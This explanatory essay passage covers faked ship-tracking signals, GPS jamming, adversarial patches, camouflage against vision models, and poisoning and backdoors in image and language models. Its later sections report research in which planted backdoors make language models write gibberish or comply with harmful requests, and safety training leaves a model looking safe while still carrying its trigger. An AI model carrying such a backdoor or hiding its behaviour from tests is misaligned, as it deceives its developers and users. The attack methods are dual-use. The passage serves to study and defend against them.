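Bergman warns that such a track could support a false story about a warship or even be used to justify an attack on it. He thinks the real passage on June 23 could have been more dangerous than the invented one. If *Defender* had sailed with its AIS off, a forger could have supplied a track showing it closer to shore or manoeuvring aggressively. That lie would have been harder to refute than the invented voyage to Sevastopol, because the ship was in the area and Russia did object to its passage.

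The Russian navy would hardly have believed the false track, because its own ships and aircraft were watching *Defender*. A false AIS track near a well-defended coast is therefore unlikely to start a war by mistake. It is more useful to a government that already wants to use force and needs a pretext to show its public and other states. Governments have invented pretexts for war before. According to RUSI's commentary, escalation is usually more deliberate than people think. In June 2021, Russia chose not to escalate even over a real intrusion, at least by its own account of the law.

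Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, told the BBC that the military impact was limited because warships would never use AIS in times of tension or war. According to the BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*, the Ministry of Defence reported no operational impact on the carrier group but said that manipulating AIS could cause a serious incident. Switching AIS off stops observers from tracking a ship through it, but Kessler and Zorri note that it also makes the ship easier to impersonate, because there is no real signal to compare with the false one.

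False tracks may be exposed too late to help in a crisis. Bergman's investigation took months, and USNI News did not report the false voyage of *Defender* until days after it appeared. Easy forgery also makes true records less credible. Bergman thinks *Defender* probably kept its AIS on to prove that it was passing peacefully, but a hostile government could call that record a fake too, citing the false Sevastopol track as a precedent.

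### Who did it?

Nobody has publicly proved who made the tracks. Bergman told the BBC he didn't know who was responsible or how the data got in. His best guess is that someone used a simulator program like the one behind the yacht races. He first suspected that the false positions came through one corrupted shore station, but several stations had reported them. One in Gdynia, Poland, supposedly picked up a signal from a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away, which is too far for any ordinary antenna. Other false positions came through receivers close to the ship's supposed position.

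At least in Odessa, someone deliberately falsified the tracks of these particular warships, rather than displacing them as a side effect of GPS interference. In *Who "Moved" the Position of a U.S. Navy Ship* (2021), which discusses the *Ross* and the two earlier ships, navigation security specialist Dana Goward observes that no other vessels seem to have moved on the map, whereas Russia's usual GPS spoofing affects every receiver over a wide area.

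The case that Russia faked the tracks is an inference from the choice of targets. All but two of the nearly 100 vessels belonged to NATO members or their allies, and 11 of them appeared to enter Russian waters or the disputed waters around Crimea. Unnamed defence sources suggested Russian involvement, and some experts lean towards the same view. RUSI's commentary largely assumes Russia was responsible but offers only guesses about the motive, such as mischief or an attempt to build up evidence of hostile intent before the real passage. Bateman's *HMS Defender* reports that Anders Puck Nielsen, a Danish naval analyst, thought whoever did it was warning the crews that their plans were known.

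The two exceptions were Russian warships, which appeared to enter Ukrainian and Polish waters in June 2021. The false tracks could have been cover for a Russian operation, or the work of someone with no loyalty to either side. The technical skill required doesn't help identify who made them, because a racing website had already produced convincing tracks. Russia remains the most plausible suspect, but the evidence is far too weak to justify retaliation.

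### Shipowners who hide their voyages

Much of the false AIS data since then has had a commercial purpose. Global Fishing Watch (2023) describes four tankers that reported positions off Bulgaria and Romania for days or weeks in early 2023, while the evidence placed them hundreds of miles to the east. One of them, the *Tivy Gold*, was missing from eleven radar images. A shore antenna in Kerch, 400 miles from its reported position, was receiving its broadcasts. Such cases differ from the false warships because a real ship was transmitting, and its radio signal revealed roughly where it was.

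The likely aim was to visit Russian ports without the authorities noticing. But three of the four tankers used a berth for sunflower oil, and one delivered 34,500 tonnes of it to India, so the cargo wasn't necessarily sanctioned crude. Bergman thinks transmitters with built-in spoofing modes may be making the practice more common.

By 2026, shipowners also had to worry about drones. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) reports that on August 27 the Russian-flagged tanker *Pirop* appeared near the Bosporus and about 800 km away at the same time. Turkey requires ships in the strait to broadcast their positions, so some tankers briefly sent their true position while the false one continued. Several repeated exactly the same coordinates, although a ship at anchor always drifts a little. These shared features suggest that the tankers used the same equipment,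 and perhaps that someone organised the faking, but they don't show that the Russian state did.

IUMI's *Stats Snacks*, a bulletin from the marine insurers' association, reports that false calls at the Iraqi port of Khor al Zubair have outnumbered real ones in every month since the war with Iran began. They rose from 45 to 57 percent of reported traffic. The United States has blockaded Iranian ports in the Gulf, and a false call in Iraq presumably lets a tanker pass off Iranian oil as Iraqi. Ma (2026), in *Forget the U.S. Navy*, describes other ships near Hormuz that falsely identified themselves as "Chinese" or "Muslim" in the hope that Iran would spare them.

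### Interference by states

Armed forces mostly corrupt ship positions differently, by interfering with satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals, so receivers lose their position. Spoofing makes receivers calculate a wrong position, which the ship may then broadcast on AIS without the crew knowing.

Outside interference and a ship's own operators can both falsify its reported position on the same day. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) traces the *Skipper*, a 333-metre tanker that US forces later seized. For about half an hour on July 5, 2025, outside interference made the reported positions of ships jump into circles at an Iranian oil terminal. A few hours later, the *Skipper* began to report movements that no real ship would make, most likely because its operators were falsifying them. A radar image early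 the next morning showed empty water at its reported position.

Much of the interference in the Baltic may affect ships only as a side effect. *Россия блокирует сигнал GPS в Балтийском море*, an August 2026 report by the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал, explains Russian jamming there as a defence against Ukrainian drones and says it also leaves civilian ships without navigation. Strong interference affected Stockholm, Gotland, Helsinki and Tallinn from November 21 to 23, 2026, the same weekend that drones attacked the Russian cargo ship *Sparta II* in the Gulf of Finland. Sweden's transport agency saw no sign of a natural cause but refused to blame a foreign state without specific evidence, according to InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026). A Danish naval officer suspected Russia. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026)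 reports that an analyst traced the Stockholm interference to a ship that had switched off its AIS. If the analyst is right, the missing AIS signal hid the source of the jamming.

The problem is worse in the Gulf. Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) reports that jamming near the Strait of Hormuz affects up to 1,000 ships a day and that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation. Chatham House's *Conflict in the Strait of Hormuz is spilling into the Indian Ocean* (2026) warns that jamming, silent ships and false identities together make a navy more likely to misread what a merchant ship is doing.

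The closest recent parallel to the false warships appeared in the Gulf over the weekend of November 21 and 22, 2026. MarineTraffic's map showed an Iranian supertanker called *Khat Shekan*, Persian for "Line Breaker", starting to leave, and by Monday it seemed to have passed the US blockade. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that it had no permanent ship number and no earlier voyages. According to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026), its call sign belonged to a chemical tanker that was in Spain at the time, and satellite images showed no ship making the journey. The tracking company TankerTrackers declared it a fake within hours. At about the same time, President Trump was threatening that any Iranian ship that tried to break the blockade would end up "at the bottom of the sea". Analysts thought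 that Tehran might be sending a message, but nobody has traced the signal.

*Khat Shekan* was easy to expose because it was a clumsy fake and specialists were watching. Ordinary traffic through the strait is now much harder to establish. *Fog of War Deepens in Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the British navy's shipping security office counted 254 passages in the week to October 14, 2026, of which only 42 were visible on AIS. The other 212 came from US figures that the office could not verify. Ships have good reason to turn AIS off, since an official advisory warned that those with it on were at greater risk of attack. The American commander in the region put the week's traffic at about 400 ships, though he may have meant different dates, while Iran's army chief insisted that the strait was closed. To check these claims, outsiders depend mostly on figures from the US, which is a party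 to the war.

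## Fooling automated image analysis: printed patterns, tyres, stripes and decoys

Bergman exposed some of the false warship tracks by checking satellite images of the right stretch of sea and finding no ship there. Nobody checks most images that closely. Software searches them first, and a host that knows this can change how its equipment looks so that the software misses it. An adversarial input is an object or image designed to make a model err. For overhead imagery (pictures taken from satellites, aircraft or drones), researchers have mostly tried adversarial patches, which are printed patterns placed on or near a vehicle. Armies at war have used cruder things, such as old tyres, paint and dummies.

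### How a pattern lowers a detector's score

A detector is a model that draws boxes around the objects it finds in an image. YOLOv3, a widely used detector, divides the image into grids of cells at three scales and proposes three boxes for each cell. Each box gets an objectness score between 0 and 1, which is roughly the model's confidence that the box contains an object. The analyst sees only boxes that score above a threshold chosen by the operator, often 0.5, so a car that scores 0.3 is not marked on the screen.

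The score is calculated from the image's pixels. Anyone with a copy of the model can work out how making each pixel slightly redder or darker would change the score. Engineers train a detector by adjusting the model until it gives the right answers on a fixed set of pictures, whereas an attacker leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the picture until the answer is wrong.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, started with a patch of random colours and pasted it onto the cars in hundreds of aerial photographs. They ran the detector, changed the colours slightly, and repeated this to make the following sum as small as possible:

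L = S + 0.01 × N + 2.5 × T

S is the highest objectness score in the picture. N measures how far the patch's colours are from those a printer can produce, and T measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. In each round, the researchers randomly varied the patch's size, angle, brightness and contrast so that the pattern wouldn't depend on one exact view.

The weight given to the smoothness term T strongly affects how well a patch works. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) varied this weight in simulation. With no smoothing, the patch lowered the objectness score by 33 percent on average. The reduction was 81 percent with a weight of 1 and 47 percent with a weight of 40, which turned the patch into an almost uniform colour.

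### Altering the image or altering the scene

An attacker who can alter the image after the camera has taken it doesn't need to print anything and can fit a new pattern to each picture. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured how much this helps, using 24 simulated aerial frames and a model that labelled each pixel as vehicle or something else. A patch fitted to a single frame made the model stop recognising 47 percent of the vehicle pixels outside the patch. A patch that had to work for every vehicle, height and placement reduced this to 6.5 percent, or 3 percent if it also had to be printable.

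But this attacker needs access to the images. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that an intruder inside a military network could probably do something more destructive than alter images. They consider the attack more realistic when one service collects the images and another analyses them, because someone could alter the images in between. Authenticating the images would expose the change.

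A printed pattern, like an inflatable tank, gets past authentication and requires no hacking. But it is hard to design one that still fools the model after the printer, sunlight, distance and camera angle have changed how it appears in the image.

### Patches on real cars

Du and colleagues, at two universities in South Australia, used printed patches to fool an object detector outdoors. They trained the detector, YOLOv3, on overhead pictures of cars and designed the patches with full access to the model. One patch was an A0 sheet of paper (1.19 by 0.84 metres) for the car's roof. Another was three strips, each 3.2 metres long, laid on the ground so that a driver could park inside the pattern. They filmed a side street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

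In the side street, the roof patch lowered the average objectness score by 66 to 80 percent. In the car park, it lowered the score by 79 percent for a blue car in the shade, 49 percent for a grey car in the sun and 25 percent for a white one in the sun. In the example images from Du and colleagues, scores fell from above 0.9 to between 0.29 and 0.40, below the usual threshold, though a lower average doesn't always mean the detector misses the car.

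The printed test had no control, such as an ordinary poster of the same size. In the simulated car park, a patch of random colours lowered the score by 51 percent. The printed patches on the grey and white cars lowered it by no more than that, so their effect could have come from just covering the roof, although the simulated and printed figures use slightly different averages. In the simulated side street, random colours lowered the score by only 29 percent, so the optimised pattern probably did make a difference there.

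Woo and Lee simulated the same side street with the same type of detector and the same patch sizes, and added an arrangement with strips on only two sides of the car. The table also gives average precision, a standard accuracy score that falls when a detector misses cars or detects cars that aren't there. The score was 56 percent without any patch.

| Patch | Score reduction, optimised | Score reduction, random colours | Average precision, optimised | Average precision, random colours |
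|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 73% | 29% | 6% | 20% |
| Strips on three sides | 86% | 21% | 7% | 27% |
| Strips on two sides | 67% | 16% | 11% | 40% |

The strips on three sides reduced the score most in simulation, but the roof patch reduced it more when printed. For the grey car standing in the sun, the printed roof patch lowered the score by 75 percent and the strips by 57 percent. For the white car, the roof patch lowered it by about 72 percent and the strips by about 25 percent. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on exact placement relative to the car, which is easy in simulation, while a roof patch moves with the car.

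Their 2026 paper, however, appears to reuse Du and colleagues' 2021 measurements rather than report a second printed test. Its results for printed patterns match the 2021 results row for row, the total number of video frames is the same, and the caption of the results table cites the 2021 paper. The comparison between printed roof patterns and printed strips is therefore still based on two parked cars.

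### A Jeep in the Mojave Desert

Hartnett and colleagues, mostly at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried a harder setting and failed. They hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached printed paper patches, up to 4 feet square, to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They then ran the footage through four versions of a detector called Faster R-CNN and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

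The same patches had worked when the researchers pasted them into images digitally. For a version of the detector trained on drone pictures of a Humvee, the larger patch reduced average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random patch had no effect. But recall, the share of real vehicles the detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The patch mostly made the detector report vehicles that weren't there, so it would have done little to help a host hide a Humvee from this version.

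Hartnett and colleagues ruled out the printing and the desert setting as explanations. The printed patches produced false detections when photographed close up with a phone, and the digital patches worked on the desert footage.

The researchers think scale is the most likely cause. One patch was 160 pixels wide, and each pixel in the satellite images used to design it covers 30 centimetres of ground, so the digital patch represented something 48 metres wide. The researchers printed it on a sheet 1.2 metres wide. In a digital test, shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5 percent of its original size cancelled the effect entirely. Adding random resizing to the design process didn't help.

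The paper concludes that adversarial examples pose no serious threat to overhead detectors, at least with current methods. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one method of attack, and the researchers say they explored only a small part of the possible settings. But their failure does show that success in digital tests is poor evidence that a patch will work in the field.

### Printer limits and toy vehicles

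Shrestha and colleagues studied how well a patch works when its design accounts for practical limits from the start. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found that the printed colours were about 46 percent less vivid than the ones requested. They then designed decals that used only colours the printer could make, fit on a vehicle's roof or cargo bed, and had no details too fine for an airborne camera to capture.

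The researchers tested the decals on 2,534 simulated views of a box truck and two pickups that they had not used in the design. They counted an attack as successful only if the model found the vehicle without the decal and missed it with the decal. As a control, they repeated the test with an ordinary decal of the same size.

The ordinary decal, used as a control, produced much of the same effect on detectors. Against a detector called FCOS, the optimised decal succeeded 5.3 percent of the time and the ordinary decal 4.9 percent. Optimising the pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points against any of the four detectors. Models that label every pixel were more vulnerable, but the optimised decal added about 60 points against one and less than 2 against another.

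Restricting the design to colours the printer could produce made the decal more effective against three of the six standard pixel-labelling models and less effective against two of the four detectors. Shrestha and colleagues tested whether the palette's duller colours or its smaller number of colours explained these results, and found that neither did.

Height had a much clearer effect. Against one pixel-labelling model, with the camera almost directly overhead, the decal succeeded 69 percent of the time at 19 to 30 metres, 18 percent at 30 to 40 metres and 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. The decal also became less effective as the camera moved to the side, and it never worked when the camera was more than 60 degrees from the vertical.

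For the printed test, they put small decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each pose with and without the decal, from distances corresponding to real flying heights. The decal never worked in the 21 pairs of photographs taken within the simulated range of heights. It worked once, when photographed from closer than that range.

Twenty-one pairs are too few to show that the decal doesn't work, even though it failed in all of them. The researchers calculate that its true success rate could be as high as 13.3 percent, which is above the 12.1 percent the simulation had predicted. If the decal worked 12.1 percent of the time, it would still fail in all 21 pairs in about 7 out of 100 such tests. The pairs also came from only seven camera poses, so they weren't fully independent. If each pose counted as one trial, the upper limit would be about 35 percent.

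Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee as a second independent study that found a gap between simulated and printed attacks, but Woo and Lee's printed results appear to come from the 2021 test. That leaves the desert experiment as the only independent failure Shrestha and colleagues can cite.

### Why the results differ

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues |
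|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Three cars | A Jeep | Two die-cast models |
| Camera height | 40 and 60 m | Mostly about 120 m | Equivalent to 21–49 m |
| Detector | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
| Printed result | Average score fell by 25–80% | No effect in any frame | No success in 21 pairs |

The size of the pattern in the image is probably the most important difference. Du and colleagues designed their patches for the size they would appear in the image, but the desert patches were far smaller on the ground than in the design. The simulated results for height fit this explanation.

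It also limits how far these experiments apply to satellites. Du and colleagues present their results as a warning about satellite imagery, but their cameras were 40 and 60 metres up. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, their roof patch would cover about four pixels by three, which leaves no room for a detailed pattern. A host would need a far larger pattern, and one 48 metres wide would be hard for a person viewing the image to miss.

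Du and colleagues had full access to the detector, but a host would rarely have such access to a rival's military model. Access alone isn't enough, either. Shrestha and colleagues had full access to RetinaNet when they designed their decal, yet optimising it added less than 2 points in simulation. Their task was harder because one decal had to work on unfamiliar vehicles from many heights and angles, whereas Du and colleagues designed each patch for one place and one height, using hundreds of photographs of that place.

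A host without access to the real model could design a pattern on a similar one and hope that it fools both. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World*, report that this can work. They put the pattern in the background, leaving the target uncovered, and say that it transferred well between various aerial detectors. Shrestha and colleagues, by contrast, found very small effects on detectors they hadn't designed their decals for, but those decals went on the vehicle, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

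The studies also count success differently. Suppose a patch lowers a car's score from 0.95 to 0.55. Du and colleagues would record a 42 percent reduction, while Shrestha and colleagues would record a failure because the detector still finds the car. Without an ordinary poster as a control, nobody can tell how much of a reduction the pattern caused.

All three tests of printed patches used types of detector from 2015 to 2018, so they are weak evidence of how the models in a system like Maven would respond. A host would face the same uncertainty, because it can test a patch on its own copy of some detector but can't see the rival's results. It may never find out whether the patch worked.

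### Tyres on Russian bombers

A satellite image from August 28, 2023 shows a Russian Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres on its wings and fuselage. Ukraine was attacking the base with drones, and around that time it also began using missiles that find their targets by comparing infrared camera images with stored pictures. Radio jamming doesn't affect this method. Tyres break up the aircraft's outline, so the images may no longer match. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to physically protect the aircraft from drones.

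The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presents remarks by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation that Russia wanted to confuse image-matching missiles. Her remarks were less specific than that: she called tyres on wings a classic example of something that makes it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. She gave no success rate and didn't describe an actual attack.

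Moore's main concern was how long it takes to respond. If retraining a model to recognise planes with tyres on their wings takes six months, she said, the adversary can put something else there the next day and break the model again. She wanted users to be able to label new images themselves and have the model retrained quickly.

Ukraine's strikes on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 would be a useful test of the tyres only if someone could establish which aircraft had them and whether a person or a program chose the point of impact. A bomber with tyres might have survived because the drone missed for some other reason. If a person was steering by video, the loss of such a bomber wouldn't show that tyres fail against software, because people can easily recognise these aircraft even with tyres on them.

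### Striped trucks in Ukraine

Around the beginning of June 2026, pictures of Russian military trucks with bold stripes appeared online. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks with at least two different patterns. The stripes resemble the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships, which made it hard for an enemy to judge a ship's speed and direction. They are apparently meant to stop Ukrainian drones with image recognition from identifying the trucks.

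In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys, who works on navigation at the University of Texas, explains that striped paint could work because it makes a truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles the pictures the model learned from. Nobody needs a copy of the model to do this, because it's a safe guess that the training pictures contain few zebra-striped trucks. The laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) adds that models often rely on very specific features to recognise an object, so hiding those features can be enough to fool them.

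Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain its model on thousands of images of striped vehicles, but Russia could then change the pattern, and Ukraine would have to retrain it again. Chapple also expects any vivid pattern to be useful only for a short time in *Zebra Trucks*, his June 2026 report for Radio Free Europe. Engineers could presumably speed up the retraining by digitally adding stripes to existing images. But repainting a truck is also quick, so the advantage may keep shifting between the two sides.

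Retraining can also cause new errors. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a France 24 article reprinted by Modern Ghana, quotes an analyst, Marijan, who warns that a system trained too hard on one pattern may flag things that merely look similar, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. The stripes could then cause more false alarms even after they stopped hiding trucks.

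It is unclear whether the stripes have saved any trucks. A Ukrainian officer told UNITED24 Media that they wouldn't stop his side from burning the vehicles, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) quotes a more telling source, a Russian military channel, which said the paint was unlikely to affect the algorithms in current attack drones but that only practice would show.

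A drone with a thermal camera can also find the truck by its heat. According to SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI Era Dazzle Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks*, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express expects the pattern to have no effect on thermal sensors. That may not always hold, according to an expert comment in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), because some paint reduces the heat a vehicle gives off and crews can add thermal camouflage. Human pilots also still fly many of the drones, and a zebra-striped truck is easy for them to notice.

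### Chinese writing on "counter-AI warfare"

Russia seems to be improvising, while Chinese military writers have made deceiving enemy AI a subject of its own. In a May 2020 article on the risks of military AI in general, PLA Daily (2020), the newspaper of China's armed forces, warned that AI algorithms built on big data were still vulnerable to poisoned data. Five years later, the newspaper was describing how to exploit such weaknesses in an enemy's systems.

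Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* summarises the later writing, which divides "counter-AI warfare" into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data include planting false training examples and using coatings and transmitters to imitate a different vehicle's radar, heat and visual signature, and its engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use inputs that exploit a model's weak spots, which would include adversarial patches. Attacks on computing power include strikes on data centres and floods of electromagnetic noise that keep the enemy's computers busy. The newspaper argued that attacking all three at once was the most reliable approach.

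In an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Red Force's commander set out dummy guns and imitated the signals of real units. The decoys fooled the Blue Force's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. Blue fired on them at night and appeared to destroy Red's artillery in waves, but the firing revealed where Blue's own guns were. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers stopped the action and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its firing units.

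Defense One gives no date for the exercise and doesn't say how much the software or Blue's officers contributed to the mistake, and dummy guns have fooled people without any AI. Newspaper articles about a method don't show that Chinese units can use it against a real enemy. But Chinese companies do sell suitable equipment, such as camouflage against several types of sensor and full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts.

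In April 2025, PLA Daily warned that China's own commanders could become dependent on AI. It recommended adding deception to simulations and war games so that officers practise spotting bad AI advice and overruling it. An air force drone regiment had already mixed real and fake targets in a drill in August 2023. Officers who have seen their own system mistake a decoy for a real target have a better idea of how far to trust it.

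### Optimised patterns and plain decoys

| | Optimised pattern | Tyres or stripes | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes to make | A print, a suitable model and often many photographs of the site | Old tyres or paint | Anything from a wooden dummy to a heated, moving replica |
| Knowledge of the rival's model | Often full access | A guess about what the training pictures lack | None for a simple dummy |
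| Effect on a person who sees the image | Little, if the vehicle is still visible | Little | Can be convincing |
| Effect on radar and heat sensors | Probably little | Tyres may change the heat image, paint usually less | Depends on how the maker built it |

Printing a patch costs very little, and Hartnett and colleagues designed theirs on a single desktop computer. The hard part is getting the rival's model or one that is similar enough, which money can't guarantee. A decoy costs more to build but doesn't require access to the model, because it copies the features that any model or person would use to recognise the real thing. Retraining also works less well against a good decoy, since a model that learns to ignore everything resembling it may start to ignore real equipment.

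Good decoys are getting more expensive, however. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 wouldn't fool anyone by itself, because advanced algorithms would dismiss it immediately. A believable decoy would also need the right signature and realistic activity around it, such as crews and vehicles coming and going. An observer who watches a site for weeks is therefore harder to fool than a missile that has it in view for a few seconds. Treaty monitors usually have weeks to watch, and they can compare visual and radar images of the same site.

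A decoy mainly raises the false alarm rate, while patterns, tyres and stripes are mostly meant to lower the hit rate, which is more useful to a host that wants to cheat on an agreement. An optimised pattern could have an advantage here, because analysts who look only at what the software has flagged never see a missile launcher that scores 0.3. They could remove much of this advantage by regularly checking a random sample of the images in which the software found nothing.

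## Poisoning what the models learn from

A host that prints an adversarial patch usually has to guess how the rival's model works. If it can plant examples in the model's training data, it can choose in advance what the model will miss. Chinese military writers list this technique, called data poisoning, among the ways to attack an enemy's AI. The most precise form leaves a backdoor, which stays hidden until its trigger appears. A cruder form floods the web with propaganda in the hope that language models will repeat it.

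### A hypothetical backdoor in an image model

Suppose an intelligence agency trains a model to find military trucks in satellite images. It has 10,000 pictures of trucks, each with a box drawn around the truck. A rival manages to add 100 more pictures, in which the trucks have a white cross on the roof and no box around them. The cross is the only consistent difference between the trucks with a box and those without one, so the model learns to find every truck except those with a white cross. The rival can then paint the cross on any truck it wants to hide.

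The agency would normally test the model on pictures kept out of training. If these come from a clean source, none of the trucks has a white cross, and the model scores as well as an unpoisoned one. If the agency instead set aside a tenth of its own collection, about ten of the poisoned pictures end up in the test. Their labels are wrong too, so missing these trucks counts as correct.

The trigger has to be rare. A common one would disrupt the model's everyday work and make its users suspicious, according to *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. A backdoor could make it classify anyone wearing a particular military patch as a civilian.

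Researchers have already hidden objects from detectors in this way. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) includes a photograph in which a patch hides one zebra from a detector that still finds all the others. Test teams also made triggers that worked only on one type of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. To make a trigger that specific, they put the same patch on other objects during training and labelled those correctly, so that the model wouldn't react to the patch alone.

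Training teaches the model to respond to a backdoor trigger, so the trigger can be a plain shape several metres wide, unlike the fine patterns that failed in the Mojave Desert. It still has to show up in the image, so anyone who looks at it will see both the cross and the truck. Checking a random sample of images in which the software found nothing would therefore help against backdoors too.

The hard part for the rival is gaining access to the training data. A host can paint crosses on its trucks and let satellites photograph them, but if the agency's staff then draw boxes around those trucks, the model learns to detect them, which is the opposite of what the host wants. For this simple attack, the rival has to corrupt the labels as well, perhaps through a contractor who draws the boxes. More sophisticated methods can poison a model even when every label is correct. The rival could also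 tamper with a public dataset or a ready-made model that the agency builds on. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all such outside material. An insider can also directly edit the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

### The 250-document experiment

Language models are more exposed to poisoning than image models because they learn from billions of web pages that anyone can write. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share, such as 0.1 percent, which would make large models fairly safe because they learn from more text and the attacker would have to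 plant more of it.

The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and trained three models for each combination.

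Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test this, the team ran 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the outputs' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded.

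With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every size of model. With 100, the attack didn't work. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text for the largest models, compared with 0.0035 percent for the smallest. The same number probably worked at every size because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken what the models learn from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

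In a separate experiment, the team tested how later clean training affects a backdoor. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They then trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In the main experiment, the poisoned documents appeared throughout training, so there was no long clean period at the end that could have weakened the backdoor.

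The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The team planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely reduced the backdoor's success. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom a rival could infiltrate.

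These results are still far from a usable attack on an intelligence agency. Gibberish is easy to notice, and a rival would rather have a summary that reads normally but leaves out a missile. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behaviour takes more documents. They also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to publish them and get them past the developer's filters. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. All the models worked with text, so the 250-document figure can't be used to estimate how many pictures it would take to poison an image model.

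There is some evidence that backdoors can survive later training. Reese and colleagues describe a study that poisoned 0.1 percent of the initial training data, in which three of four types of attack still had a measurable effect after later training. In another study, safety training failed to remove backdoors that researchers had planted. It sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer in tests without being safer.

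### TrojAI's two ways of finding a backdoor

In 2019, IARPA announced the TrojAI research programme to find backdoors, also called trojans, in finished models. It was designed for cases where the buyer of a model can't inspect its training data. Test teams built 19,264 models in total, about half of them with a backdoor. Research groups wrote detectors, and the US standards institute NIST ran these on models the groups had never seen.

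One method, weight analysis, looks for unusual patterns in the model's weights without running the model. A simple version lists all the weights and learns from known clean and backdoored models which ones differ. Another version looks for unusually large weights leading to one category, which tend to appear because a trigger often has to push every kind of picture into the same category. Once trained, such a detector can check a new model very quickly.

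In the other method, trigger inversion, defenders run the model and search for a small change to its input that reliably makes it err. The calculation is much the same as the one used to design adversarial patches. If they find a small pattern that makes the model miss every truck, that pattern may be the trigger.

Each score below is an AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

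| Test round | Weight analysis (simple version) | Trigger inversion (best listed result) |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

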